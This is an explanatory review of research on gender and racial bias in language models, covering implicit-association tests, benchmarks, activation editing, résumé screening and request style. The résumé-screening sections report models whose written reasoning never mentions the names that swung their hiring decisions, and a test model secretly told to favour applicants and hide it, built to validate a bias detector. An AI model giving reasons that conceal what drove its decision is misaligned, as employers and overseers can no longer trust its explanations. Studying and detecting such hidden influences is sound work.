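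| Test | Before post-training | After post-training | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agreeing with the link | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: making the link | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training almost eliminated the bias on one test and made it much worse on the other. Both versions had learned from the same text, so the difference between them must come from post-training.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the cause was the double meaning of "black" and "white", which can refer to races or colours. To find out which meaning a model was representing, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They did this in three steps with the smaller Llama 3 8B.

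1. Run the model on a word-pairing prompt and save its activations for "black" and "white".
2. Run it on a question that asks whether a placeholder refers to race or colour, and put the saved activations where those of the placeholder would be.
3. Record how much the probabilities of the answers "race" and "color" change compared with an ordinary run.

The score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", so a positive score means the model represents the words more as colours than as races. After post-training, the score was 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 for prompts explicitly about colours. Before post-training, it was −0.022, which means the model represented both meanings about equally. The post-trained model could still represent race when the prompt made the racial meaning clear, scoring −0.345 with names such as DeShawn and Jake.

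Sun and colleagues conclude that the safeguards a model learns in post-training probably act only when the model represents race, as it does when asked an explicit question. A word list that never mentions people doesn't activate them, so the model pairs the words by association.

Sun and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the bias by adding information about race, whereas INLP and LEACE remove information about a group. In one experiment, they took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the model was processing the word lists. In the post-trained Llama 3 8B, this reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. In another experiment, they trained the model on 431 examples that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, with answers that treated the words as races. This reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. Changing only the first 20 of the model's 32 layers, the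 successive stages in which it processes text, worked just as well (42.3%), while changing only the last 12 reduced biased pairings only to 58.7%.

The training also helped on explicit tests. When it affected only the early layers, agreement with stereotypes fell from 61.1% to 11.5%, and biased answers to BBQ's questions about race fell from 46.5% to 26.4%. But the model also more often made a well-meaning remark without answering the question, in 3.7% of responses after training the early layers and 16.8% after training all of them, compared with 0.7% before. Such remarks could make the results on the word lists look better than they are, because the measure counts any response without a biased pairing as unbiased.

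Some of the pairings may also have nothing to do with race. Revolvers are often black, so a model could pair "black" with "revolver" because of the colour. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for judging harm to readers, but it does not show that the model would treat Black people worse. When names replaced the colour words, only 38.5% of the post-trained model's pairings followed the stereotype, below the 50% expected by chance.

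The explanation also fits gender less well than race. Bai and colleagues' results for race are consistent with it, since GPT-4 scored 0.998 when assigning pleasant and unpleasant words to "white" and "black", but almost exactly zero when assigning them to typical surnames. In their career test, however, GPT-4 still scored 0.76 with first names, and a model probably associates Julia and Ben with a gender. It is more plausible that post-training made GPT-4 careful in statements and opinions about women, and that sorting a list of words was too different for this training to apply. Sun and colleagues propose studying how post-training changes the links between gendered words and occupations, which would test this directly.

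### Two benchmarks called ImplicitBBQ

Bai and colleagues' comparison of explicit and implicit bias is flawed because the two tests allow different answers. On BBQ, GPT-4 could answer that the text did not give enough information, and it got its near-perfect score by doing so. The word-association prompt offers only Julia or Ben and allows no other text. Part of the gap may therefore come from the question format. Two benchmarks, both called ImplicitBBQ, avoid this problem by keeping BBQ's questions and the option to give no definite answer, and changing only how the text conveys a person's group.

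Wagh and Srivastava (2025), in *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not*, had GPT-4.1 rewrite BBQ's questions so that names, clothes or behaviour replaced the explicit labels. GPT-4o's accuracy on 5,671 questions about gender fell from 98.1% with the original wording to 93.9% with the new wording. Nearly all the new mistakes came on questions where the text didn't give enough information to choose a person. GPT-4o wrongly chose one 10.0% of the time on these questions, up from 2.3%.

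The drop is weak evidence of gender bias. In the printed example, "a man and a woman were late" became "Taylor and Morgan were late", and the model was then asked who the secretary was. Taylor and Morgan can both be women or men, so picking one of them cannot reflect a gender stereotype. Wagh and Srivastava acknowledge that such names may explain part of the drop. They also measured only whether answers were right, not whether the wrong ones followed stereotypes.

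The other *ImplicitBBQ*, published in 2026 by a different group, was more careful about both. It avoids names because a name can signal religion, region and ethnicity as well as gender, and because some names change gender between languages (Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French). Instead, it calls people "Person A" and "Person B" and adds a characteristic, such as having a beard. The researchers took 140 characteristics from a database of common-sense associations and asked 110 people in 25 countries which group, if any, each one brought to mind. They kept the 60 on which people substantially agreed.

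For questions that the text does not answer, the bias score combines how often a model guesses with how often its guesses are stereotyped:

*S* = (share of questions on which it guesses) × (2 × stereotyped share of guesses − 1)

If a model guesses on half the questions and 80% of its guesses fit the stereotype, *S* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A model that guesses on every question but favours neither group scores 0.

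Gender had the lowest implicit bias of the six kinds of group tested, and several models scored close to zero. But among the eight models with downloadable weights, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.38, GPT-OSS-120B 0.32 and Qwen3-32B 0.31. These are large models, so size did not prevent the bias. The other models may have scored low because about half of all research on bias in language technology concerns gender. When the designers replaced the characteristics with irrelevant ones, such as owning a blue pen, all eight models correctly declined to guess at least 93% of the time, so the characteristics had prompted the guesses, not the odd style of the text.

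Accuracy alone is a poor measure of bias, as the results for three commercial models show. Across all six kinds of group, GPT-5 mini correctly declined to guess on 89% of the explicit questions but only 42% of the implicit ones. Wagh and Srivastava's measure would have shown a large drop in fairness. Yet the model's bias score was slightly lower on the implicit questions, at 0.09 compared with 0.12, because its extra guesses did not favour the stereotype.

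### Instructions, examples and written reasoning

*ImplicitBBQ* also tested three ways to reduce bias by changing only the prompt. The first was an instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes, the second added five worked examples from the benchmark to that instruction, and the third was a request for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In the eight models with downloadable weights, the average implicit bias score fell from 0.31 to 0.13 with the fairness instruction alone, 0.06 with the examples and 0.13 with reasoning. For gender alone, the examples reduced it to 0.01.

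Written reasoning (chain of thought) had the least consistent effect. It nearly eliminated the bias of Qwen3-32B (0.28 to 0.02) and roughly halved that of Llama-3.3-70B (0.39 to 0.18), but Phi-4-mini became slightly more biased (0.28 to 0.30). Such reasoning can establish that the text does not answer the question, but it can also produce a justification for a stereotyped guess.

We can use the score's formula to examine whether the remedies made the guesses fairer or only less frequent. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages over all six kinds of group.

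| Prompt | Correctly declined to guess | Bias score | Stereotyped share of remaining guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27% | 0.31 | about 71% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 56% | 0.13 | about 65% |
| Fairness instruction and examples | 89% | 0.06 | about 77% |

Most of the improvement came from models guessing less often. When they did guess, they followed stereotypes about as much as before. The change is useful for a chat assistant that can say it does not know, but much less useful when the model has to choose, for example when a user asks which of two people should lead a project. The examples also came from the benchmark itself, so the models may have learned that "unknown" is often the right answer to questions in this format.

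Telling a model to be fair has also helped on the word-association test, where the model cannot decline to answer. When Bai and colleagues added an instruction to treat people of all groups equally, GPT-4's average score over 21 stereotypes fell from 0.40 to 0.24. Some remedies change the model through further training. Borah and Mihalcea (2024) found that gender stereotypes grew stronger when groups of chat models debated how to assign tasks to people and reached agreement. According to Wagh and Srivastava's summary, the best remedy combined further training with prompts that used examples to help the models reflect on their own answers. In 2026, Wei, Abdullah and Huang had models write balanced moral judgements of stories that differed only in the characters' gender, then trained the models on those judgements. This reduced gender bias on several benchmarks, including the original BBQ.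 But BBQ states gender openly, so that result does not show whether implicit associations also changed.

### What the word lists predict

When a model is asked to put Julia or Ben after each word in a list about weddings and offices, it may just be giving the most obvious answers. A person who rejected the stereotype might give the same answers because the puzzle seemed to call for them. On this view, the test measures whether a model has learned that a stereotype exists, and a model that had not would be worse at recognising sexism. Bai and colleagues partly agree. They do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because it might then be unable to detect stereotypes, and they recommend the test as a first sign of where to look for discrimination.

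Psychologists disagree about how well implicit measures predict what people do, and Bai and colleagues describe the findings as mixed for both people and language models. They also caution against comparing the two kinds of score directly, since the human test measures how quickly people respond and theirs records which words a model chooses. Because the human test may not predict behaviour well, resembling it does little to support the adapted test, which has to be judged by how well it predicts what models do.

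To measure this, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the word test and the decision in the same prompt, 617 times across the 21 stereotypes. The correlation between the word score and the decision was 0.35, so the scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in decisions. Averaging the results for each stereotype raised the correlation to 0.65. Bias measured from the embeddings of a separate OpenAI model correlated less strongly with GPT-4's decisions (0.19, or 0.47 when averaged by stereotype).

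They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a biased decision from the word score *b*:

log-odds of a biased decision = 0.457 + 0.986 *b*

Each additional point of bias multiplies the odds by *e*^0.986, or about 2.68. Bai and colleagues describe this as the chance increasing by about 2.68, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. For a model with a word score of 0, meaning it showed no bias on the word list, the formula gives a 61% probability of a biased decision. With the maximum score of 1, it gives 81%.

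The link between word associations and decisions is probably weaker in ordinary use than in this experiment. The decisions used the same names and themes as the word lists, and Bai and colleagues accept that this limits how far the result applies to real tasks. Putting both tests in one prompt may also have strengthened the link, because GPT-4 had just written "Julia" next to "wedding" when it chose someone to lead the wedding workshop. If a model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers, the two tests would correlate even if the word list had created the preference. With Llama 3 8B, the word score again predicted decisions, but the estimate came from only 133 usable responses and was barely distinguishable from zero.

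Defenders of the test can still point out that the decisions were biased. Across the eight models, the man got the career workshop 74% of the time, though no one had asked for a stereotype. This evidence doesn't depend on the word lists, which suggests researchers would do better to test decisions directly. Jessica similarly proposes giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to use models for, such as summarising and ranking job applicants' résumés, and comparing the models' bias with that of the people who do those tasks now. Her reason is that a chat model accepts any prompt, so a tester can always find some that produce a large effect, and there is no agreed way to choose a representative sample.

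## Résumé screening when the model does not mention gender

Jessica proposed screening job applicants as one of the everyday tasks for testing chat models, and recruitment companies already use language models for it. Researchers usually test for bias by submitting the same résumé under different names, a method borrowed from studies of human employers. In early tests of this kind on language models, adding a sentence against discrimination to the prompt removed most of the difference between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this stopped working when the prompt was more like a real hiring task, and that the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

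### Instructions that worked only in simple tests

Karvonen and Marks used up to 120 real résumés from people in information technology. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White woman or man, then asked a model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The others warned it not to favour or disfavour any group, told it to check for hidden assumptions, or explained the principles of fair hiring at length.

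More realistic versions of the simple prompt added a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also included an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. With these additions, average interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring women over men and Black candidates over White ones.

The paper's main figures show race, where the gaps were largest. The table gives the results for gender, calculated from the appendix and averaged over the four instructions. Each number is the interview rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

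| Model | Simple prompt | Meta details | Meta details, written reasoning | Meta details, written reasoning, "top 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |

For Claude, the first two columns use Sonnet 4 and the others use 3.5 Sonnet, because Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone under the "top 10%" rule. GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points even with the simple prompt, so the instructions had not fully removed gender bias in that case either.

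Some gaps are much larger than the averages. Under the "top 10%" rule, Gemini accepted 49.6% of the women and 35.6% of the men when its prompt contained the longest instruction, which warns that a model might consistently favour one group.

Asking for written reasoning seemed to reduce the gap, but the gap returned under the stricter rule. Karvonen and Marks conclude that nobody can reliably predict which combination of details will produce bias. Differences in acceptance rates may partly explain why the gap returned. When Gemini gave reasons, it accepted 82–93% of candidates without the stricter rule and 36–57% with it. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to the cutoff for gender to change the decision, so the test can miss a preference that would affect a selective employer's hiring.

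The researchers deleted the passages on diversity from Meta's description of its culture, since these might have encouraged the model to favour women, but the preference remained about as strong.

In a Japanese experiment, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked five models to score 60 résumés from 1 to 10, each under 12 female and 12 male names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender also had no detectable effect; the estimated reduction in the difference was 0.02 points.

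### Sixty-three changed decisions

An employer may not be able to catch this bias by reading the model's chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in conditions where their decisions were significantly biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

The next test used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering. The prompt described a job at Meta with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview places. Claude's interview rates were 10–11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, its decision depended on the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never cited a demographic factor.

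One of these résumés describes an IT specialist with a military background. The candidate got an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, and Claude wrote that "the core IT skills are transferable". Claude rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker, citing the same government background and an outdated résumé format. It had noted both weaknesses for Williams but gave them less weight. Either answer would look reasonable on its own.

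This pair differs in race as well as gender, so it cannot show which changed the decision. Some of the 63 reversals may also come from ordinary variation between runs, though that variation would not consistently favour the same groups.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to solve a problem, as in difficult mathematics. A model can judge a résumé without it, then produce a plausible justification for whatever it decided. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found signs that the later layers of some models represented demographic information that the written reasoning left out. They caution that they tested few models and could have picked out a pattern by chance.

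### Moving activations to a midpoint

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' activations as the models processed the résumés. They used affine concept editing, a method from Marshall and colleagues that requires access to a model's internals, so they could apply it only to openly available models.

The method first needs texts that differ in the gender they signal. The researchers took these from artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which let them test whether a gender direction found in one kind of text also works on real résumés. The procedure for each layer of the model has four steps:

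1. Average the activations for texts about women to get *r*₊, and those for texts about men to get *r*₋.
2. Find the gender direction. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation *σ*, so that coordinates with naturally large values do not dominate. This gives *d* = (*r*₊ − *r*₋) / (*σ* + 0.0001). Scale *d* to length 1 and call the result *u*.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the two averages along this direction: *b* = ½(*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*).
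4. When the model reads a résumé, shift every activation *v* to the midpoint: *v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*.

The program does the same for race, and edits the activations for every token in every layer.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average is (5, 5) for women and (2, 1) for men. The difference is (3, 4), so *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The averages have projections of 7 and 2 on *u*, so the midpoint *b* is 4.5.

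A résumé with a woman's name produces the activation (6, 3). Its projection is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. The edited activation is therefore

(6, 3) − 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.1, 1.8)

With a man's name, the same résumé produces (4.2, 0.6), whose projection is 3. This is 1.5 below the midpoint, so the edit adds 1.5*u* and again gives (5.1, 1.8). The next layer receives the same input in both cases.

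Hard debiasing and INLP set the projection to zero, which would move the woman's activation by 6 units in this example rather than 1.5. In preliminary tests, such large changes left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Affine concept editing makes smaller changes, but this version lacks LEACE's guarantee that no linear classifier can recover gender from the edited activations. Dividing by *σ* can tilt *u* away from the line between the two averages, so the average activations for women and men may still differ after the edit.

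### What the editing achieved and what it cost

The table shows the gender gap before and after editing, again calculated from the appendix and averaged over the four instructions. Negative numbers mean the model favoured men. The last column gives the percentage-point change in score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Meta details | Meta details, edited | General Motors details, "top 10%" | General Motors details, "top 10%", edited | MMLU |
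|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 | −3.7 |

The remaining average gaps, including those for race, were all below 2.5 points. Results for individual instructions varied more. When Gemma-3 12B was told to check for hidden assumptions, editing increased the gender gap from 3.6 to 5.4 points.

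Editing also changed the share of candidates some models accepted. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that does not fully explain the increase. Under the shortest instruction, acceptance rose from 43% to 72% for White candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. Removing the preference would not by itself raise both rates, so an employer would also need to check whether the edited model still selects suitable candidates.

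The experiments on gender used names and pronouns, which are explicit cues. To test implicit cues, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of the alumni network of one of four colleges, two historically Black and two predominantly White. Mistral favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. After editing, it favoured those from the predominantly White colleges by 1.0. The result is encouraging because the researchers had found the race direction without using college names. But they ran no equivalent test for gender, with cues such as a women's college or a career break, so it remains unknown whether the method works for implicit gender cues.

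Employers without access to a model's internals can remove the name from each résumé. Hoffstedde and colleagues report that this eliminated almost all of the preference for women (0.135 of 0.139 points). However, the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical, and any remaining gap had to be noise. The experiment shows that names caused the difference, but not that a model would treat women and men alike when their real résumés differ in other ways. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

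### An automated search for unmentioned biases

Testers can only look for biases they have thought of. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated both choosing what to test and running the test. They applied their method to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For the hiring task, they paired résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset with job descriptions.

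1. A program groups similar applications and selects 30 varied examples. OpenAI's o3 model reads them and suggests factors that might sway a biased evaluator, such as gender or writing style. It does not see the decisions of the model under test.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one factor. For gender, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" or "He/him" to "She/her".
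3. A third model checks whether the versions differ in other relevant ways. In the hiring task, this check eliminated 167 of 257 factors. One was résumé length, because shortening a résumé also removed the candidate's achievements.
4. The model under test judges both versions and explains its decisions. The program drops a factor if the explanations cite it too often, and tests statistically whether the others affect decisions.

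The statistical method, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Let *n*₁ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the woman, and *n*₂ the number in which it accepts only the man. If gender has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. A common form of the test calculates

(*n*₁ − *n*₂)² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Suppose a model accepts only the woman in 65 of 1,000 pairs and only the man in 35. The gap is 3 points and the statistic is 900/100 = 9. Chance would produce a value at least that large about three times in a thousand, so the result passes the usual threshold of 5%. But a search that tests 80 factors at that threshold would produce about four false alarms, so the method divides the threshold by the number of factors, which gives about 0.06%. The result doesn't pass this stricter threshold, though a split of 70 to 30, a gap of 4 points,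 would.

A factor counts as unmentioned if it appears as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues chose this threshold partly to allow for errors by the model that reads the explanations. They tested the method on a model they had secretly instructed to favour certain applicants and hide it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and always identified the favoured group correctly.

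In the hiring task, five of the seven models showed gender effects that they did not mention, ranging from 2.8 to 5.1 points. All of these effects favoured women, as did every gender effect in the other two tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 such effects across six of the models, but not all are independent, because they often tested the same model with several versions of the gender cue.

In one example from the admissions task, the applicant had top grades, a business and a modest score on the SAT, a US entrance exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher Taylor, calling the score a "significant hurdle". It admitted Christina Taylor, who had the same record, and wrote that the score might not fully reflect her potential.

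A model with no unmentioned gender effect may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had no such effect in hiring, but it often commented on applicants' demographics, which excluded many factors from the search for unmentioned effects. Arcuschin and colleagues also compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with an ordinary chat model built on the same base, and the reasoning model was no more open about what influenced its decisions. On the loan task, both cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected their decisions. The two models had the same number of unmentioned biases, but only the reasoning model had one about gender.

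### Why the two studies disagree about mentions of gender

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of gender in the reasoning they examined, but Arcuschin and colleagues had to drop several gender tests because the models cited gender too often. In the hiring task, they dropped two of the six versions of the gender cue for Claude Sonnet 4, although the other four had effects that the model did not mention.

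One likely reason the models did not mention gender is that Karvonen and Marks signaled it with names and pronouns, which a model can easily pass over. Some of the automated variations were much more conspicuous, such as "male Director of Information Technology". People seldom write a phrase like that on a résumé, so a model is more likely to comment on it.

The counting method also differed. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair if either of its two explanations cited gender, including paraphrases and statements that gender was not a factor. The model used to check the explanations agreed with human judges on 84% of a sample, and most of its errors were false positives. But looser counting cannot fully explain the difference in results, since a keyword search should also have found a sentence dismissing gender.

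The prompts may have mattered too. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, which could have discouraged the models from discussing gender, and usually asked for only one or two sentences of reasoning. The admissions prompt in the later study had no such warning and included an instruction to consider "all relevant factors" step by step. But length alone does not explain the difference, because Claude 4 Sonnet wrote long justifications for the 63 changed decisions without mentioning gender. Nobody has varied the cue, the prompt and the counting rule separately on the same model.

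A model can mention gender without relying on it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's demographics but described them as irrelevant. In admissions decisions, it sometimes cited demographics as an advantage. An employer therefore has to compare decisions on paired résumés even when the model mentions gender.

### When the preference changes direction

Models do not always favour women in hiring tests, and the wording of the job advertisement can affect the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 job advertisements with "agentic" words such as "competitive" and 20 with "communal" words such as "supportive". Six small models then rated, from 1 to 10, how well each job suited candidates whose profiles differed only in stated gender.

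| Candidate | Agentic advertisement | Communal advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |
| Women minus men | −0.13 | 0.42 |

Women scored slightly lower than men for the first kind of job and higher for the second. The change in wording significantly affected women's scores but not men's. When the researchers showed only the job titles, the effect disappeared, so it seems to depend on the descriptions.

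The evidence for a reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. Kitahara and Yamaguchi did not test whether women's and men's scores differed within either kind of advertisement, and −0.13 is a small gap. The change was significant for women but not for men, which does not prove that the two changes differ.

Asking the model a different question can also reverse the direction of the bias. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. They asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. The models generally rated women as more qualified and were about 14% more likely to hire them, but five of the seven offered women less money on average.

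The overall difference in pay was small, under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries. The largest difference was 11 cents, for consulting jobs with the model Mistral. Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a line about diversity and fair evaluation reliably reduced the biases. Asking for reasons also made the models 15–40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the prompt and on whether names or pronouns signalled gender.

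Switching to Japanese did not reverse the preference for women. Hoffstedde and colleagues used Japanese prompts, names and résumé formats, partly because men have historically dominated management in Japan. Four of the five models significantly favoured women, while Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference without the added instruction. On average, the models favoured women for jobs as doctors and finance managers as well as nurses and secretaries. However, the researchers had adapted the résumés from American ones, so the careers they described were not typically Japanese.

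### Overcorrection or an artefact of the test

One explanation for the preference is overcorrection, in which post-training meant to stop models from disadvantaging women leads them to favor women instead. Fulgu and Capraro explained GPT's choice of female writers in a similar way. The preference appears in models from several companies and in decisions about jobs, loans and university places, which supports this explanation. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite a study by Rozado that found the preference in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions. In their own experiment, it was strongest in extensively post-trained commercial models from American companies.

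That comparison involves only five models, which also differ in training text and size. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe overcorrection as a hypothesis for which they have no direct evidence.

Others suspect that the tests themselves produce the preference. A résumé that says "(she/her)" after the name draws attention to gender, and a model may respond as if someone were testing it for discrimination. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that models might compensate when a question seems likely to expose bias, or that their test was too shallow to detect implicit bias. Consistent with this, women's advantage in qualification ratings was clearest when pronouns signalled gender. Gao and Kreiss, cited by Hoffstedde and colleagues, found that slight changes to a prompt can reverse the direction of bias.

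Conspicuous cues cannot fully explain the preference for women, because the Japanese experiment found it with names as the only gender cue and no instruction about fairness. But a simple rule of favouring women would not explain why models offered them less pay.

Both explanations could be true, because post-training could have taught models to favour women mainly when gender is noticeable and the question resembles a test of discrimination. Researchers could test this by comparing the same model before and after post-training, as Arcuschin and colleagues propose, and by varying how noticeable the gender cue is.

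Even a clear preference for female names would not show that a model treats women better in practice, because a chat model could raise a woman's score for her name and lower it for a career break or a modest description of her work.

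## Requests written in a style more common among women

In the résumé tests, the gender cues described the person the model was judging. A chat model also receives cues about its user, because every request is written in someone's style. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested whether models write different professional documents when a request is written in a style more common among women.

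The researchers used four features that studies have found more often in women's English: hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words ("we", "our"). The style they associate with men is more direct and uses "I", "my" and neutral adjectives. "Women's style" and "men's style" are shorthand for these two sets of features, and many people don't write in the style associated with their gender.

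### Two rewrites of each request

Van Koevering and Field started with 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chat models. The requests were for emails (200), job applications (200) and resignation letters (27). GPT-4 rewrote each one twice, once in a style more common among men and once in a style more common among women. For example, one request became "Compose an email to schedule a Mid-year review with your team" in the men's style and "Let's compose an email together to arrange our mid-year appraisal with our team" in the women's style.

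An ordinary counterfactual pair differs in a word or two, but here the whole sentence changes, so a rewrite could also change what the user is asking for. To check this, three people compared 60 rewrites with the originals and judged, by majority vote, that 57 kept the same request.

Raters also judged how realistic the requests sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Real requests averaged 4.37 and the men's versions 4.33, but the women's versions averaged only 3.35. GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated the women's style. Hedges appear in about 5% of full-sentence requests in WildChat and tag questions in under 1%, whereas the women's versions of the email requests contained nine hedges on average. Some of the effect may therefore be a reaction to oddly worded requests.

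A few rewrites may also contain explicit gender cues. GPT-4's instructions for the women's style called for more pronouns, including "she" and "her". One user requested a cover letter for a sailing instructor without giving the instructor's gender. The women's version mentions "her passion for the water", while the men's version does not specify a gender. The women's version is also longer, at 64 words compared with 18.

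### Plainer and less formal answers

The models were GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. Van Koevering and Field measured vocabulary by average word length and readability by the Flesch score, which is higher for easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Their formality score depends on the percentage of words of each type:

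*F* = ½ (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100)

Across the models, requests in the women's style generally led to shorter words and more readable text. The pattern was clearest for emails and job applications. The table gives GPT-4's averages. The formality scores come from the main experiment, and the other figures come from a repeat in which the requests also gave a name to sign with.

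| Measure | Emails, women's style | Emails, men's style | Job applications, women's style | Job applications, men's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| Flesch score | 53.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Formality | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |

Most of these differences are too small for a reader to notice in a single letter, although the paper calls the effects large. The gap in reading level is less than half a school grade. For resignation letters, the difference in GPT-4's formality was significant in one of the paper's analyses but not in another, which is unsurprising with only 27 requests.

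The evidence that women's style leads to shorter answers is weaker still. The number of words differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, and that difference was not significant in the repeat, which was analysed with a test that ignores the pairing of requests.

Part of the gap in formality may come from text outside the requested document. In the example above, the model answered the men's version with the email, but began its answer to the women's version with "I'd be happy to help you" and a few more conversational sentences, a natural reply to "Let's compose an email together". The paper applied its measures to the models' responses and does not mention removing such openings.

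A short opening could have a noticeable effect. Suppose an email has 200 words and a formality score of 63, and the model adds an opening of 30 words with a score of 45. The score is an average over words, so the whole response gets

(200 × 63 + 30 × 45) / 230 = 60.7

This is most of the change needed to reach the 60.2 in the table, even though the email is the same. The explanation works only if the openings are much more common in response to the women's style, which researchers could check by scoring the documents alone.

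Plainer text is not necessarily worse, and many guides to business writing recommend it. Van Koevering and Field had GPT-4 compare 105 pairs of its own job applications and resignation letters, but they did not ask employers or colleagues to judge the letters. GPT-4 judged the writer of the men's-style version more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the women's-style version more competent in 11, with 67 ties. The results for "smarter" were similar, while those for seniority and power were closer. The researchers treat this comparison as preliminary because it covered only some of one model's documents.

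### Whether the models echo the request

A model that matches its user's tone might give formal answers to formal requests. To test whether this explained their results, Van Koevering and Field calculated how much of the variation in the readability and formality of GPT-4's responses they could predict from the same property of the request. The readability of the request accounted for 25% of the variation in the readability of job applications and 8% for emails. Formality accounted for about 8% in emails, even though the two styles of request differed in formality by 15 points. They conclude that simple mirroring cannot explain the results.

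A property that accounts for a low percentage of the variation could still explain the effect, because the effect is also small. Suppose the formality scores of the emails have a standard deviation of 6, an invented but plausible figure. A gap of 2.9 points between two groups of equal size then accounts for (2.9/2)²/6², or about 6% of the variation, so a property that accounts for 8% could explain the whole gap. A more direct test would compare requests in the two styles that are equally formal and equally long.

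The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 was copying the features themselves. Its emails contained 1.5 hedges on average when the request was in the women's style and 1.0 when it was in the men's. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the request's style into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (effect on copied features × effect of those features on the answer)

The copied features explained part of the difference for only a few measures. The model was therefore doing more than repeating "maybe" and "we".

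Politeness provides further evidence that GPT-4 did not simply copy the style of the requests. Polite wording was at least seven times as common in the women's-style requests, yet the responses did not differ significantly in politeness. Their level of politeness seems to have depended on the document being written. GPT-4 may still have answered conversational requests in a more conversational tone.

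### Style compared with sign-off names

To compare style with an explicit gender cue, Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a first name to each request. They used the ten most common women's names and the ten most common men's names in the 1990 US census, and paired names of each gender with each style.

The names had virtually no effect, and no measure of complexity differed significantly by name for any kind of document. Job applications requested in the women's style had an average reading level of 13.35 with women's names and 13.21 with men's. In the men's style, the averages were 13.72 and 13.73. The effects of style were about as large as before.

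The comparison somewhat favours style, because GPT-4 rewrote the whole request to change the style, while the name added only one line. The task matters too. Names changed decisions in the résumé tests, where the model had to judge the person named, but here it only had to put the name at the end of a letter. Still, a tester who changed only the names would have missed the effect of style.

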